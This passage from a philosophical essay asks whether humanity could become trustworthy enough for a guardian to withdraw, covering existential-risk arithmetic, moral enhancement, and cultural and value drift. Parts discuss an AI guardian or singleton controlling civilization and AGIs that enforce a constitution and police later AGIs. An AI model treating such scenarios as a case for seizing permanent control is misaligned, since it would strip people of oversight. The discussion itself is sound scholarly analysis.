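The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that those who believe greater wisdom will make humanity much safer have not given good reasons for that belief. His 2022 paper, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, considers a perilous period with a 20 per cent risk of existential catastrophe in each century. Humanity would have a 64 per cent chance of surviving two such centuries, about 11 per cent for ten and about 1 per cent for twenty, so greater wisdom would be little use if it took 2,000 years to arrive. It would also have to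 reduce the risk enormously. In one of his safer futures, the later risk is 0.01 per cent a century, 2,000 times lower than in the perilous period.

Thorstad is mainly concerned with how much good people can do by preventing extinction now. If the current perils last two centuries and the risk then falls to 0.01 per cent a century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth as much as 160 more centuries of human life. If the perils last fifty centuries, the same cut is worth only a tenth of one century. His doubts about whether the danger will end matter just as much to anyone who hopes a guardian could leave.

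The danger would also have to stay low. In an online discussion of his work, Thorstad contrasts a world where risk drops ten-thousandfold within 200 years and never rises again with one where it drops just as far but spikes from time to time. Suppose the risk is 0.01 per cent in most centuries but returns to 20 per cent in one century out of every ten. Humanity would then have only about an 11 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, even though nine centuries in ten would be very safe. One of the errors Thorstad discusses in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) is looking at cumulative risk, the total over a long time, instead of the risk in each period. A safe century does not lower the risk in later ones unless it brings some lasting change.

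Thorstad considers three reasons for expecting the danger to fall. Sagan, and more recently the philosopher Toby Ord, hope that humanity's wisdom will catch up with its power. Thorstad objects that neither explains why wisdom should grow so much or how it would make people so much safer. Ord looks to virtues of civilization as a whole, such as patience and unity. Thorstad doubts that voters would accept a government much more patient than they are. He also argues that greater unity would have a limited effect. If a country with 5 per cent of the world's population came to care about everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect, so preventing extinction would become at most twenty times as important to it.

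This last argument seems to miss the main benefit of unity. Two countries on the brink of nuclear war undervalue the rest of humanity, but each also fears that the other will strike first. If they became one country, or trusted each other completely, that reason for war would disappear, and the risk might fall by much more than a factor of twenty. Unity would do much less to reduce the risk from a lone biologist with a grudge.

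A second reason for optimism comes from economics. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as societies get richer, they gain less from further consumption and have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they should spend more on safety. In his model, risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. Thorstad thinks this is probably the best of the arguments, but he objects that the worst dangers come from new technology, not consumption. Safety research can be dangerous too, since a machine that pushes asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it. Countries may also spend too little, because each would rather let the others pay. According to a comment in the forum discussion *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the model's optimistic result comes from assuming that safety research reduces risk exponentially, and fast. If that assumption is wrong, people could become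 very rich and still be in danger.

The third reason is that humanity may spread to other planets. Thorstad agrees that this would help against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the natural risk over the next century at one in 10,000 and the total risk at one in six, so removing all the natural risk would barely reduce the total. Settlements might do more against home-made pathogens, which would have to travel between planets. Sotos models each inhabited planet as a separate civilization, because there is no reason to assume that one attack would end them all. But he expects civilizations to master biotechnology before they settle other planets, so they would face the danger before settlements could protect them.

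Thorstad sets aside the possibility that an AI might take control of civilization and manage the risks itself, because he says the subject is too large for his paper. If his other doubts are right, they strengthen the case for a guardian and weaken the hope that it could leave safely, because the risk might rise again once it had gone.

### What uncertainty about the risk changes

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, challenges the use of a constant annual risk of extinction. It takes the figure of 0.1 per cent a year from the *Stern Review*, a British report on the economics of climate change. At that rate, humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century but less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving 10,000 years. The author finds the estimate for a century plausible but the estimate for 10,000 years much too low.

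One reason is that some dangers come only once. Inventing superintelligent AI might kill everyone, but if humanity survives, the danger may not return. Other suspected dangers may not exist. The author also subjectively estimates that there is perhaps a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival, such as a benign AI with a permanent advantage over all its competitors.

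The point about uncertainty is right, and it also corrects a mistake by Sotos, who claims that civilization will do worse than his model predicts if people's yearly chances of acting vary around an average. This holds when the chances differ between individuals, because one person who is certain to use the weapon dooms everybody, however good the rest are. But it doesn't hold when everyone has the same unknown chance. Suppose humanity is equally likely to face no risk or a risk of 0.2 per cent a year. Its chance of surviving 10,000 years is then about 50 per cent, whereas a known risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the average of the two, would make it one in 22,000.

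So people may be much more likely to survive without a guardian than a constant hazard suggests, but this does not give them the 90 per cent chance they were looking for. They would be relying on human nature being safe, with an even chance of being wrong. The danger from empowered individuals also lasts as long as people can make the pathogen at home, because somebody could do it in any year, however many years have passed without an attack.

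### How reliable is the guardian?

The same arithmetic applies to the guardian, which is in effect a population of one. A century without a failure shows only that its chance of failing is probably below 3 per cent a year. It too would need about 285,000 years without a failure to show, by its record alone, that it had a 90 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years. If its yearly chance of failing never falls, it will eventually fail as well. Someone who refuses to trust people until their record proves them safe should not trust the guardian on its record either.

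The guardian's own risk also determines how reliable people must be to be safer without it. If the hazards on both sides stay constant, Np must be smaller than the yearly risk of living under guard, which includes the guardian's own failures and any attacks it doesn't stop. If that risk is one in 100,000 a year, a population of eight billion would need a p below about 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁵. If the risk were a hundred times higher, the limit on p would be a hundred times higher too.

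## Could people be made trustworthy enough?

If everyone could make a catastrophic weapon, people would have to be millions of times more reliable than they probably are now. One response is moral enhancement, which means changing people, by biological or other means, to improve their moral motives or judgement. Parents and teachers have always tried to do this. Persson and Savulescu, the philosophers who imagined the God Machine, think that upbringing and education improve people too slowly, and that drugs or genetic changes may also be needed.

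### The case for moral enhancement

In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, John Harris (2010) sets out Persson and Savulescu's 2008 argument before attacking it. They started from the claim that harming people is much easier than benefiting them to the same extent. Like Bostrom, they expected science to let small groups kill millions, and a few people to want to. They conceded that nobody could yet improve people's morals enough to remove the danger, and concluded that scientific progress was in one respect making things worse. They thought cognitive enhancement, which would make people cleverer through drugs or genetic changes, would add to the harm until somebody found an effective moral enhancement. If a safe one ever appeared, they thought it should be compulsory.

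*Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, a chapter of Persson and Savulescu's book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), explains why morality lags behind technology. A person can learn to operate a sophisticated machine after a little training, without repeating the work of its inventors. Absorbing moral teaching deeply enough that it governs conduct is much harder, and every generation has to start again. In the 2,500 years since the first great moral teachers, people have improved morally far less than their technology has advanced, and the atrocities in Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s showed how quickly that improvement can be lost.

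Harris, who supports most other kinds of enhancement, rejects the claim that harming is easier than helping. Persson and Savulescu pointed out that a gunman at Virginia Tech killed 32 people in a couple of minutes, while people can almost never save that many so quickly. Harris replies that in 2009 a passenger named Jasper Schuringa jumped on a man who was trying to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit, and probably saved all 290 people on board. Rescues can be quick, but Schuringa was sitting across the aisle, and a biologist preparing an attack at home would have nobody that close. An attacker can choose a time and place where no rescuer is near, which is one reason people propose a guardian that is near everyone.

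### A cure that needs the same science

Persson and Savulescu fear scientific progress, but the moral enhancement they propose depends on it. The bioethicist Elizabeth Fenton argues in *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010) that further research may show the few people who want to destroy civilization how to do it, but that without it nobody will discover how to make those people harmless. She finds it difficult, and perhaps inconsistent, to ask scientists to speed up one kind of research and slow down the rest. Gordon and Ragonese likewise argue in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* that holding back cognitive enhancement would threaten the development of moral enhancement.

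Fenton replies that Persson and Savulescu overstate the risks of cognitive enhancement and undervalue its benefits. They had compared further progress to a lottery with a 1 per cent chance of losing everything and a 2 per cent chance of a small gain, and said it would be "almost crazy" to enter. She objects that the gain looks small only to people who already live well, and would be large for people living with disease, disability or failed crops. She adds that cleverer scientists might find a way to reverse the effects of carbon emissions in time, so holding back enhancement could itself threaten humanity's survival.

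Her reply shows that stopping research would not be safe, but it doesn't show that moral enhancement would arrive before the weapons whose misuse it is meant to prevent. Suppose that amateurs will be able to make a deadly pathogen in 30 years, and that an effective moral enhancement will take 60. If cleverer scientists did everything twice as fast, the dates would be 15 and 30 years away. The dangerous period would start sooner but last 15 years instead of 30, which favours Fenton as long as each dangerous year is no worse than before. Speeding up only the research on moral motivation would shorten the dangerous period without bringing the pathogen any closer. Supporting only that research need not be inconsistent, since governments fund neuroscience and virology separately, but a drug that made all scientists cleverer would speed up both.

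A guardian could let people study moral psychology for centuries while stopping anyone from turning the by-products of that research into weapons. Education could also take as long as necessary, so the 2008 argument for urgency would be much weaker. The main question would then be whether any method could work, however long it took.

### Sympathy and a sense of justice

Persson and Savulescu want above all to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. By altruism they mean imagining what another being feels and caring about it for that being's own sake. The sense of justice starts with tit-for-tat, the habit of returning favours and retaliating for wrongs. They reject the psychologist Steven Pinker's suggestion that reason and self-interest alone would lead people to respect more and more others. A self-interested traveller could reason that he should rob and kill an injured stranger in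 the wilderness. If people felt no sympathy at all, they might care as little about the suffering of millions as about grains of sand.

If such a treatment worked, it might help psychopaths by giving them more concern for others. Persson and Savulescu suggest that psychopaths manipulate people well because they can imagine what others feel but have no concern for them.

A fanatic who believes destruction is right is a harder case, because he may already have plenty of sympathy. Someone who wants to end all life to stop all suffering might become more determined if he felt that suffering more keenly. A man avenging a massacre acts from a sense of justice. Persson and Savulescu say this sense should keep anger in proportion and away from people who don't deserve it, but the avenger may believe everyone he plans to kill is guilty.

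They also say that enhancement would make people more often do "what we take to be good". That would be disastrous in a fanatic. *Moral Blindness* (Harris, 2016) says that Persson and Savulescu later distinguished between enhancement that ensures moral improvement and enhancement that only makes people more motivated to be moral. The second kind would make the avenger more dangerous.

### Better reasoning

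Harris would rely on education and on general improvements in thinking. He argues that prejudice usually rests on false beliefs, which people can correct, and that education, public disapproval and the law have dramatically reduced racism over the last hundred years. He also stresses the danger of foolish or careless mistakes, which kindness would not remove. The astronomer Martin Rees has warned that a global village will have its global village idiots, and that one may be too many. A sympathetic technician can still misread a label through carelessness, though cleverer people might make fewer such mistakes.

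Better reasoning could also dissuade some fanatics. A man who plans to release a pathogen because he thinks a secret cabal has already poisoned his children might stop if he learned to weigh evidence. That skill would help less with someone who had made no factual mistake and simply thought a world without people would be better. He might change his mind after reflection, or he might find better arguments for his view.

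Cognitive enhancement would help least with psychopaths. Harris himself says that expertise in ethics makes people better at knowing the good, which is different from being better at doing it. A cleverer psychopath would better understand the moral reasons he was ignoring, and he would also be more capable of making a dangerous virus. This supports Persson and Savulescu (2011), who reject the idea that cognitive enhancement makes moral enhancement redundant in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*.

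### Removing the emotions that get in the way

To avoid a dispute about which motives are good, the philosopher Thomas Douglas proposes weakening "counter-moral" emotions, which interfere with moral reasoning, sympathy and every other plausible candidate for a good motive. In *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation* (2011), he imagines a judge named James who grew up among racists. James knows that feelings left over from his childhood make him harsher towards African-American defendants, so he takes a drug that reduces those feelings.

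Harris doubts that a drug could do this, because he thinks such feelings depend on beliefs. Douglas replies that psychologists have found a kind of racial bias that does not correlate with racial stereotypes. Even when a feeling comes from a false belief, it can fade while the belief remains. For example, therapists can reduce a fear of spiders by exposing patients to increasingly spider-like things, without correcting any mistakes about whether spiders are poisonous.

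He accepts that the treatment would need fine-tuning for each person and situation. Aggression helps a bystander stop an assault, and strong sympathy for a victim can make a judge unfair. Existing methods are too imprecise for this, so some attempts would make people worse. He thinks this is a reason for caution, as with most medical treatments, but does not rule out the attempt.

James already has good aims and wants to remove an obstacle to them. A psychopath who kills without anger has no such obstacle, and a fanatic might use the same drug to remove his scruples. Douglas's example is Heinrich Himmler, who believed that morality required exterminating the Jews and therefore suppressing sympathy for them. Himmler would have seen losing that sympathy as a moral improvement.

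None of this refutes Douglas, who claims only that it is sometimes permissible for individuals to enhance themselves. But even someone who received all three treatments and became kind, clever and free of hatred could still sincerely believe that humanity ought to end.

### Who decides what counts as moral?

To be sure of stopping that person, somebody would first have to decide which moral beliefs were correct, and then change what he believed. In *Better Living Through Chemistry* (2013), Robert Sparrow objects that advocates of moral enhancement assume a contested account of what it is to act morally. A sedative gas can stop an assault, but nobody would say that it had made the attacker a better person. If anything that makes good behaviour more likely counts as moral enhancement, then whisky counts, because it can give someone the courage to do the right thing once, and so does ecstasy,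 because it can fill people with compassion. Followers of Kant, and philosophers who put character first, also want people to do the right thing for the right reasons. Someone who helps a person in need should be moved by the need, and would not have been moved in the same way without it.

Sparrow adds that any actual programme would have to rank altruism against justice and choose between combinations of character traits. A state that ran one would impose a particular ideal of character on everybody, including people who reject it.

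Part of this objection loses its force if the aim is only to let a guardian retire. People would have to agree that nobody should kill billions of people, which nearly everyone already believes, but they could still disagree about how generous to be or whether justice matters more than mercy. Sparrow's stricter standard matters more. Someone who refrains from mass murder because a drug makes her feel affectionate may behave differently in a famine or a war, when affection for her own children gives her a motive to kill strangers. If nobody is watching, she has to respond well to situations that no one foresaw when she took the drug, and whether she does depends on whether she understands and accepts the reasons against killing.

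Another problem is that the people in charge of any enhancement would themselves be unenhanced, as Persson and Savulescu admit. Sparrow thinks they have no answer, because a dictator could use a technology that reliably changed motives to make people docile, and docility is probably easier to produce than virtue. Douglas gives the example of the Yale physiologist José Delgado, who used electrical brain stimulation to halt a charging bull a few feet away from him, and to throw a woman who was calmly playing the guitar into a sudden rage. In 1969 Delgado wrote of creating a "less cruel, happier, and better man". Within months other scientists were defending brain stimulation as a way to quell civil rights riots, and later some tried to "cure" homosexuality with it.

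Sparrow concludes that moral enhancement is too dangerous unless citizens are educated and respect one another's rights, and that if they are and do, it is most likely unnecessary. This is plausible for climate change and war, which depend heavily on institutions. It is much less plausible for a home-made pathogen, because a country where almost everyone is a good citizen could still contain one person who wanted to use it.

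### What the experiments have found

The evidence that biology influences moral behaviour is fairly good. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and a second player accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Persson and Savulescu report a study by Björn Wallace and colleagues in which twins played both roles. Identical twins made very similar offers and had similar minimum demands, while fraternal twins showed no such correlation, which suggests that genes affect people's sense of fairness. The primatologist Frans de Waal found a similar response in capuchin monkeys, which often refused to trade a token for a piece of cucumber when a partner received a grape for the same task, and refused more often when the partner got the grape for nothing. But they objected only when they did worse themselves, so their response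 may be closer to envy than to a sense of justice.

Such studies don't show that anyone can safely improve these traits, though some drugs do seem to affect them a little. Glannon (2018), in *Moral Enhancement as a Collective Action Problem*, cites work by Molly Crockett and colleagues, who found that serotonin influences moral judgement by affecting people's aversion to causing harm. He also cites a report by Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues that the beta-blocker propranolol reduces implicit racial bias. Persson and Savulescu put some hope in oxytocin, a hormone involved in attachment, but another study Glannon cites concludes that its social effects depend on the person and the context.

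*Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation*, a review of experiments that stimulate the brain from outside the skull, concludes that the method is likely to change only particular capacities, and not always in the desired direction. The effects could also depend heavily on context. More empathy may make people kinder to their own group but harsher in retaliating against outsiders, and people changed in this way would be hard to trust with a pathogen.

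The blog post *Moral enhancement wont work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable* (2014) quotes Persson and Savulescu's admission that nobody had found a biomedical method with precise enough effects, and that perhaps nobody ever would. They add that the field was tiny and only a few years old. In *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014) reviewed 85 publications and found that many authors overestimated what was feasible and paid remarkably little attention to safety and side effects. They recommend that researchers stop speculating about enhancing all of humanity and concentrate on treating people with moral pathologies. That may well be the best use of the research, but it would not make humanity as a whole able to live without a guardian.

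### Averages and extremes

Experiments like these usually compare the average behaviour of a treated group with that of an untreated one. The average is what matters for some problems, such as climate change, the subject of much of Persson and Savulescu's 2012 chapter. A democracy might act on climate change if most voters became a little more willing to make sacrifices for strangers and future generations. But the risk from a weapon that one person can use depends on the most dangerous person.

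To see how far a better average would help, suppose that people's unwillingness to cause a catastrophe follows a bell curve, and that the one person in a million who would do it lies at the extreme end. On a normal distribution, that person is about 4.75 standard deviations below the average. If a treatment moved everybody up by the same amount, it would have these effects on a population of eight billion:

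| Improvement, in standard deviations | Share of untreated people whom the average treated person surpasses | Dangerous people left |
|---|---|---|
| none | 50 per cent | 8,000 |
| 0.2 | 58 per cent | about 2,900 |
| 0.5 | 69 per cent | about 600 |
| 1 | 84 per cent | about 35 |
| 2 | 98 per cent | 0.06 on average |

These figures are surprisingly encouraging. An improvement of two standard deviations would make the average person better than 98 per cent of people today, which is a huge change, but people that good already exist. After such an improvement, there would be about a 94 per cent chance that no dangerous people remained.

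The result depends on the treatment working equally well on everyone. If it had no effect on one person in a hundred, and such people were as common among the dangerous as in the rest of the population, at least 80 dangerous people would remain however much the others improved. There is also little reason to think that the worst people are simply the far end of a bell curve, since someone with a delusion that he must kill everybody may have a different problem from someone who is slightly too selfish.

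A treatment could make the world more dangerous even while improving the average. Suppose it raised the average by half a standard deviation but affected people unevenly, so that the spread grew by 15 per cent. The number of dangerous people would rise from 8,000 to almost 20,000. Researchers who measured only averages would judge the treatment a success.

Ordinary trials could not detect the problem either. If one person in a million were dangerous, a trial of 1,000 randomly chosen volunteers would have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including one. Researchers could recruit violent offenders instead, but most violent offenders do not want to destroy civilization, so a treatment that worked on them might not work on people who do.

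### The people who would refuse

Even a treatment that worked on everyone would fail if the wrong people declined it. Douglas mentions a survey that asked people which of nineteen traits they would be willing to enhance by biomedical means, and empathy and kindness came last. Glannon treats such reluctance as a collective action problem. Everyone would benefit if others became less dangerous, but each person would have to accept a change to her own mind, and healthy people would have to risk their health in the trials. If enough people opted out, the programme would fail.

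If people could make pathogens at home, one dangerous person might be enough to cause a catastrophe. If 99 per cent of people accepted the treatment, and dangerous people were as willing as everyone else, 80 of the 8,000 dangerous people would refuse it. But people who want to destroy the world have a reason to avoid a drug that would remove that desire. If half of them refused, 4,000 would remain, and Bostrom's arithmetic suggests that the risk from the worst weapons would barely fall.

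This is why Persson and Savulescu originally favoured compulsion. Gibson (2020), in *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement*, quotes their comparison with education and with fluoride in drinking water, and notes that they have since moved away from such an extreme position. Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The duty to be morally enhanced*, still argue for a duty to develop and apply safe, cost-effective means of making people more likely to do what they ought to, but a duty is little help against people who ignore their duties.

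Gibson hopes to avoid compulsion by treating bad behaviour like an infection. When enough people are vaccinated, a disease cannot spread, and even the unvaccinated are safer. If people learn cruelty from one another, enhancing enough volunteers might likewise keep those who refuse from learning it. Some violence probably does spread this way, but herd immunity only prevents infections caught from other people, so it would not prevent attacks that begin independently. If each attack inspires an average of r further attacks, and r is below 1, each independent attack leads to an average of 1/(1 − r) attacks in all, counting itself. Cutting r from 0.9 to 0.1 reduces that total from 10 to about 1.1, but the total can never fall below 1, and one attack could end civilization.

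If persuasion and herd immunity are not enough, somebody has to enforce the treatment. If the treatment were a daily pill, the enforcer would have to make sure that everyone swallowed it. A single genetic change before birth would be easier to check, but inspectors would still need to find every child, including those whose parents had gone into hiding, and prevent secret clinics from reversing the change. Anyone able to do this across the world would be an external overseer with almost as much power as a guardian that watched laboratories.

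Even so, enhancement could be useful. An overseer that only had to check newborns might be less intrusive and have much less to do than one that monitored everyone for life. But as long as the world's safety depended on those checks, people would still be relying on a guardian.

### Editing and selecting minds

Posthumans might have much stronger methods than drugs. If people lived as software, engineers could in principle examine a mind in detail, change parts of it, save it, and run thousands of copies to see how each behaved. They could also select a digital mind before anyone ran it, so nobody would have to persuade a reluctant adult to accept treatment.

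Selection would need very accurate tests. Suppose two tests each caught 999 of every 1,000 dangerous minds, and their mistakes were independent. Together they would miss an average of 0.008 out of 8,000 dangerous minds, so probably none would get through. But if each test also wrongly failed 1 per cent of harmless minds, about 160 million innocent candidates out of eight billion would fail at least one. A society might accept this if failing meant only that a program was never run, but it would be terrible if the candidates were people who already existed. The tests would also have to be independent in practice, because a fanatic who was good at lying would pass both if both depended on what he said about himself.

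Copying could make testing much faster. A computer running a billion copies of a mind, each a thousand times faster than a human brain, could gather in about 2,300 years the evidence that eight billion people would need 285,000 years to gather. The designers would still have to think of every famine, war and persuasive lie that might turn a decent person into a murderer.

They would also have to put the copies through them. If the copies were conscious, the test might cause more suffering than all of human history and would look a lot like the private cruelty that Yudkowsky wanted the Sysop to prevent.

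Editing would avoid some of this if engineers understood minds well enough to see why a person refrained from killing, and could tell that she would keep refraining under any pressure. Deleting the thought of mass murder would not be enough. Harris warns that the traits that lead to wickedness are also required for any moral life. A biologist who could not imagine why anyone would release a pathogen would be bad at protecting people from someone who might. The engineers would have to leave her able to understand the idea, argue about it and prepare defences against it, while ensuring she never acted on it.

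If they managed this, they could fill a civilization with people who needed no guardian. But they could not make everyone else use the same methods, so Yudkowsky's problem would return. Somebody would have to inspect every new mind, or everyone able to create one would already have to be trustworthy.

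## Would later generations stay trustworthy?

Suppose that in one generation, nobody able to make a catastrophic weapon or create a new mind would misuse that power, and the guardian left. Later generations could still become dangerous in two ways. One is selection, in which less careful people leave more descendants than careful ones and slowly come to outnumber them. The other is value drift, in which people's motives change gradually without anyone choosing the change.

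### How a slightly less careful type takes over

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) considers a future in which people live as software and copy themselves. A copy needs no childhood, so the population could double in days. No economy could grow that fast, so unless somebody limited copying, average income would fall until few people could afford to copy themselves often. Whatever their values, those who turned resources into copies most efficiently would then spread at everyone else's expense.

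Bostrom describes two bad results. In one, people save money by handing more and more of their thinking to specialised modules, until a rich and busy civilization contains nobody who is conscious. In the other, minds stay conscious but do nothing except dull work, because those who stop for music or friendship fall behind. He argues that there is little reason to be confident that the traits that spread will be the ones people value, though he does not claim that either result will happen.

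Trustworthiness could disappear the same way if it slowed people down. Suppose careful people test every copy of themselves before running it, but one person in a million skips some tests. The time saved lets those who skip tests have 1 per cent more descendants per generation, and their descendants inherit the habit.

| Test-skippers' share of the population | Generations needed | If a generation takes 25 years | If a generation takes a day |
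|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 463 | about 11,600 years | 1.3 years |
| half | 1,388 | about 34,700 years | 3.8 years |
| 99 per cent | 1,850 | about 46,000 years | 5.1 years |

In the first row, the number of test-skippers in a population of eight billion would rise from 8,000 to 800,000. If even one bad copy could cause a catastrophe, that increase might be dangerous enough. Ordinary humans would have thousands of years to notice the trend, but people who copied themselves daily would have little more than a year.

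Natural selection would not correct this carelessness. A habit that kills the people who have it normally becomes rare, but a catastrophe that kills everyone kills careful people too, and careless people keep their advantage until it happens.

Being trustworthy need not be a handicap, however. Someone who would never release a plague loses nothing by that in ordinary work. She might even gain, since people would rather deal with a partner whose good character has been verified, and Bostrom thinks auditors may one day do this by direct inspection. The disadvantages come mostly from the precautions that go with good character, such as testing copies or giving up profitable research that might be dangerous. Refusing to cause a catastrophe could also be a disadvantage if others were willing to threaten one, since they could extort resources from anyone who would give in.

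### Why Bostrom thinks only a singleton could stop it

One remedy is to prevent dangerous types from arising. Bostrom thinks advanced societies could almost eliminate copying errors by checking each copy repeatedly against the original. But learning, new abilities and new combinations of mental modules could still produce types that nobody had predicted. To rule them out, a society might have to ban personal experimentation and stop changing. Even that would fail if the original population included some people determined to multiply. A trustworthy first generation might avoid this problem, but it would still have to let its members learn, which could change them in unpredicted ways.

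Bostrom puts more hope in changing which types spread fastest, for instance by taxing people who outsource their minds and subsidising those who do not. In the example above, a penalty that reduced the number of test-skippers' descendants by slightly more than 1 per cent would reverse the trend.

Such a tax would keep test-skippers rare but would not eliminate them. If one copy in a million newly acquires the habit, and test-skippers leave 1 per cent fewer descendants than other people, their share settles at about one in 10,000 (one in a million divided by 1 per cent), or 800,000 people in a population of eight billion. Even if they left no descendants, about 8,000 new ones would appear in every generation. The tax suits Bostrom's purpose, which is to stop consciousness and enjoyment from dying out. It is much less useful if safety requires that there be no dangerous people.

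No single country could keep up such a policy for long, because rivals without it would outgrow that country. A country that foresaw this might give up the policy early. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, so it has no outside competitors. He allows that rival powers might fight until one coalition won, and that its members might be able to bind themselves to it permanently, but that coalition would then be a singleton too.

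Bostrom defines a singleton so broadly that it need not be a permanent guardian. It could be a superintelligent machine or a world dictatorship, but also a democracy, or even a widely shared moral code that provided for its own stability and enforcement. If all posthumans upheld such a code, they would be the singleton themselves, and the guardian could leave as long as they went on enforcing the code among themselves. Bostrom also warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime global and permanent.

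### Drift through culture and upbringing

The economist Robin Hanson worries that selection among cultures has become too weak. In *Our Big Oops*, he says that three hundred years ago people lived in hundreds of thousands of largely independent, slow-changing peasant cultures. When one of them adopted customs that worked badly, war, famine or disease weakened it and its neighbours soon replaced it. Today a single elite culture dominates the world. Its members admire activists who change its norms, and cultures hardly ever die, so bad customs can accumulate. Some changes are random, but others are a return to natural tendencies, such as laziness and selfishness, that earlier cultures had trained people out of.

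Such a reversion would be a serious problem for a society that had become trustworthy through upbringing. Its children would be born with the same nature as anyone else's, and a few generations of careless parents might make the society untrustworthy again. A genetic change would last longer, but parents would still have to want their children to have it.

Hanson's evidence has little to do with whether people would cause a catastrophe. His most plausible example of harmful drift is falling fertility. By "maladaptive" he means roughly that a lineage tends to die out, which can happen even as its members grow kinder. He lists less war among the changes that drift may have brought.

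His remedies would also be dangerous in a world of empowered actors. One is to divide humanity into many small, insular cultures and let selection work on them again, though he admits that this would be hard and costly. A peasant culture that went wrong mostly ruined itself, but a culture that could make a pandemic might destroy all the others too. The cultures that survived selection would not necessarily be safer, either. Hanson expects fast-growing religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, which double about every twenty years, to dominate the world within a few centuries. At that rate, a group of a million would reach eight billion in about 260 years, whether or not it taught its children to value outsiders' lives.

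In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson sees no reason why digital minds would drift any less than humans if they inherit human culture, but he expects them to face much stronger selection. Their wages could fall to subsistence level, and poverty and war could then kill them as easily as they killed people's ancestors. *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* suggests that capitalism among AIs could be strong enough to end drift, unless people protected AIs from it out of love or prevented it out of fear. But that capitalism would replace drift with the competition that worries Bostrom, and trustworthiness would survive only if it were profitable.

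### Drift through self-modification

People who could edit their own minds might lose their trustworthiness in small steps. A researcher might reduce her anxiety to work better, then her guilt about neglecting her friends, and then her unease about risky experiments. She might approve of each step by the standards she had after the previous one, even though the result would have horrified her original self.

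*Against Coercion* (2026) gives a reason to expect better. A digital agent that regarded its values as its own could freely refuse a "Psychopathy Pill", but would look for ways to delete values that others had forced on it. That is plausible for a single large change that anyone would recognise, but the researcher is never offered one. The respect that *Against Coercion* envisions is also partly an exchange, in which each side values the other's autonomy and expects the same in return. An agent far more powerful than everyone else might no longer need anything in return.

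Bostrom suggests "safety pacts" to deal with gradual change. Before altering herself, the researcher would give friends, and perhaps a copy of her earlier self, the power to reverse any alteration she would not have approved of beforehand. This would be external oversight while it lasted, but she would have chosen it and could set an end date. Such a pact, like a monitor that its carriers can switch off, would work only for people who already wanted to stay harmless.

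### Copying values without error

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue, on the contrary, that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, could let an institution keep the same values for as long as civilization lasts. By value lock-in they mean that, after a certain time, only a few of the many values that powerful actors might have ended up with remain likely.

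Digital error correction is central to the argument that later generations would stay trustworthy. Suppose an institution keeps nine copies of a file describing its values, compares them every year, and replaces any copy that disagrees with the majority. If each copy has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption each year, the majority is wrong only if at least five go bad in the same year. The chance of that is about one in eight trillion per year, so the chance of losing the file over a billion years is only about one in 8,000. This calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, but a saboteur could attack all nine at once.

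A perfect file is useful only if somebody still acts on it. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, which researches the arrival of advanced AI, the philosopher William MacAskill describes how a dominant world power might ensure this. It could build an AGI whose goal was to enforce a constitution, give it control of the police and the army, and store copies of it in many places. Whenever later AGIs had learned enough that their goals might have shifted, the power could reload the original AGI to check the later ones. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what they had meant by the American constitution.

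In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson objects to an earlier version of this idea, arguing that living forever does not keep anyone's values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly, and old software decays too. These examples show that immortality is not enough, but a city cannot wake its founders and consult them, as later generations might with early AGIs. However, an AGI from the first century might not understand the weapons or arguments of the ten-thousandth, and if it studied long enough to understand them, its values might change too.

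Error correction also deals only with accidents. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman recognise that intelligent action could still interrupt a stable institution. MacAskill's AGI therefore watches for anyone trying to build military or police AIs that are not loyal to the constitution. Because this AGI is itself a guardian, its success would show only that values can last while a guardian protects them.

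MacAskill's essay also describes a way for values to last without enforcement. If parents could choose what their children wanted, each generation could pass on its values exactly. He points out that a dictator would not need to watch citizens he knew would never rebel. A free society would not need to watch its children either if they could be relied on never to cause a catastrophe, provided that every parent used the method and it never failed.

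Self-interest might give later generations another reason to respect earlier norms. *Eigenism* (2026) describes a scenario in which societies archive information about people so that their successors can restore them, and each generation keeps the arrangement going because it may need the same help. Successors could refuse to restore anyone destructive, and refusing would save them resources. But this sanction would not deter someone who wanted the world to end and did not want to be restored. Anyone it did deter would be behaving well only to avoid the sanction, which would not make them trustworthy.

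### Values that can improve can also decay

If descendants can't change their values, they can't correct their designers' mistakes. If eighteenth-century slave owners could have chosen their grandchildren's moral beliefs, many would have made sure the grandchildren approved of slavery. The grandchildren would have had no wish to reconsider, and would have seen their society's stability as a strength.

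The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them, and MacAskill thinks moral progress may depend on a similar turnover. People who lived forever, or who designed their successors to agree with them, might end this turnover. They might also make their own beliefs permanent. A religious zealot could make himself so certain of his faith that no evidence would ever change his mind, and social pressure might push ordinary people to do the same with whatever views were respectable at the time.

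Mutual agreement would not prevent such mistakes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that advanced AI could enforce a bargain indefinitely, even after both sides came to regret it.

But leaving values open is also risky, because a society that can discover that slavery is wrong could also decide that mass murder is right. People can be persuaded by a clever bad argument as well as a good one, and they may be unable to tell which they have heard, since those whose values have drifted usually think they have learned something.

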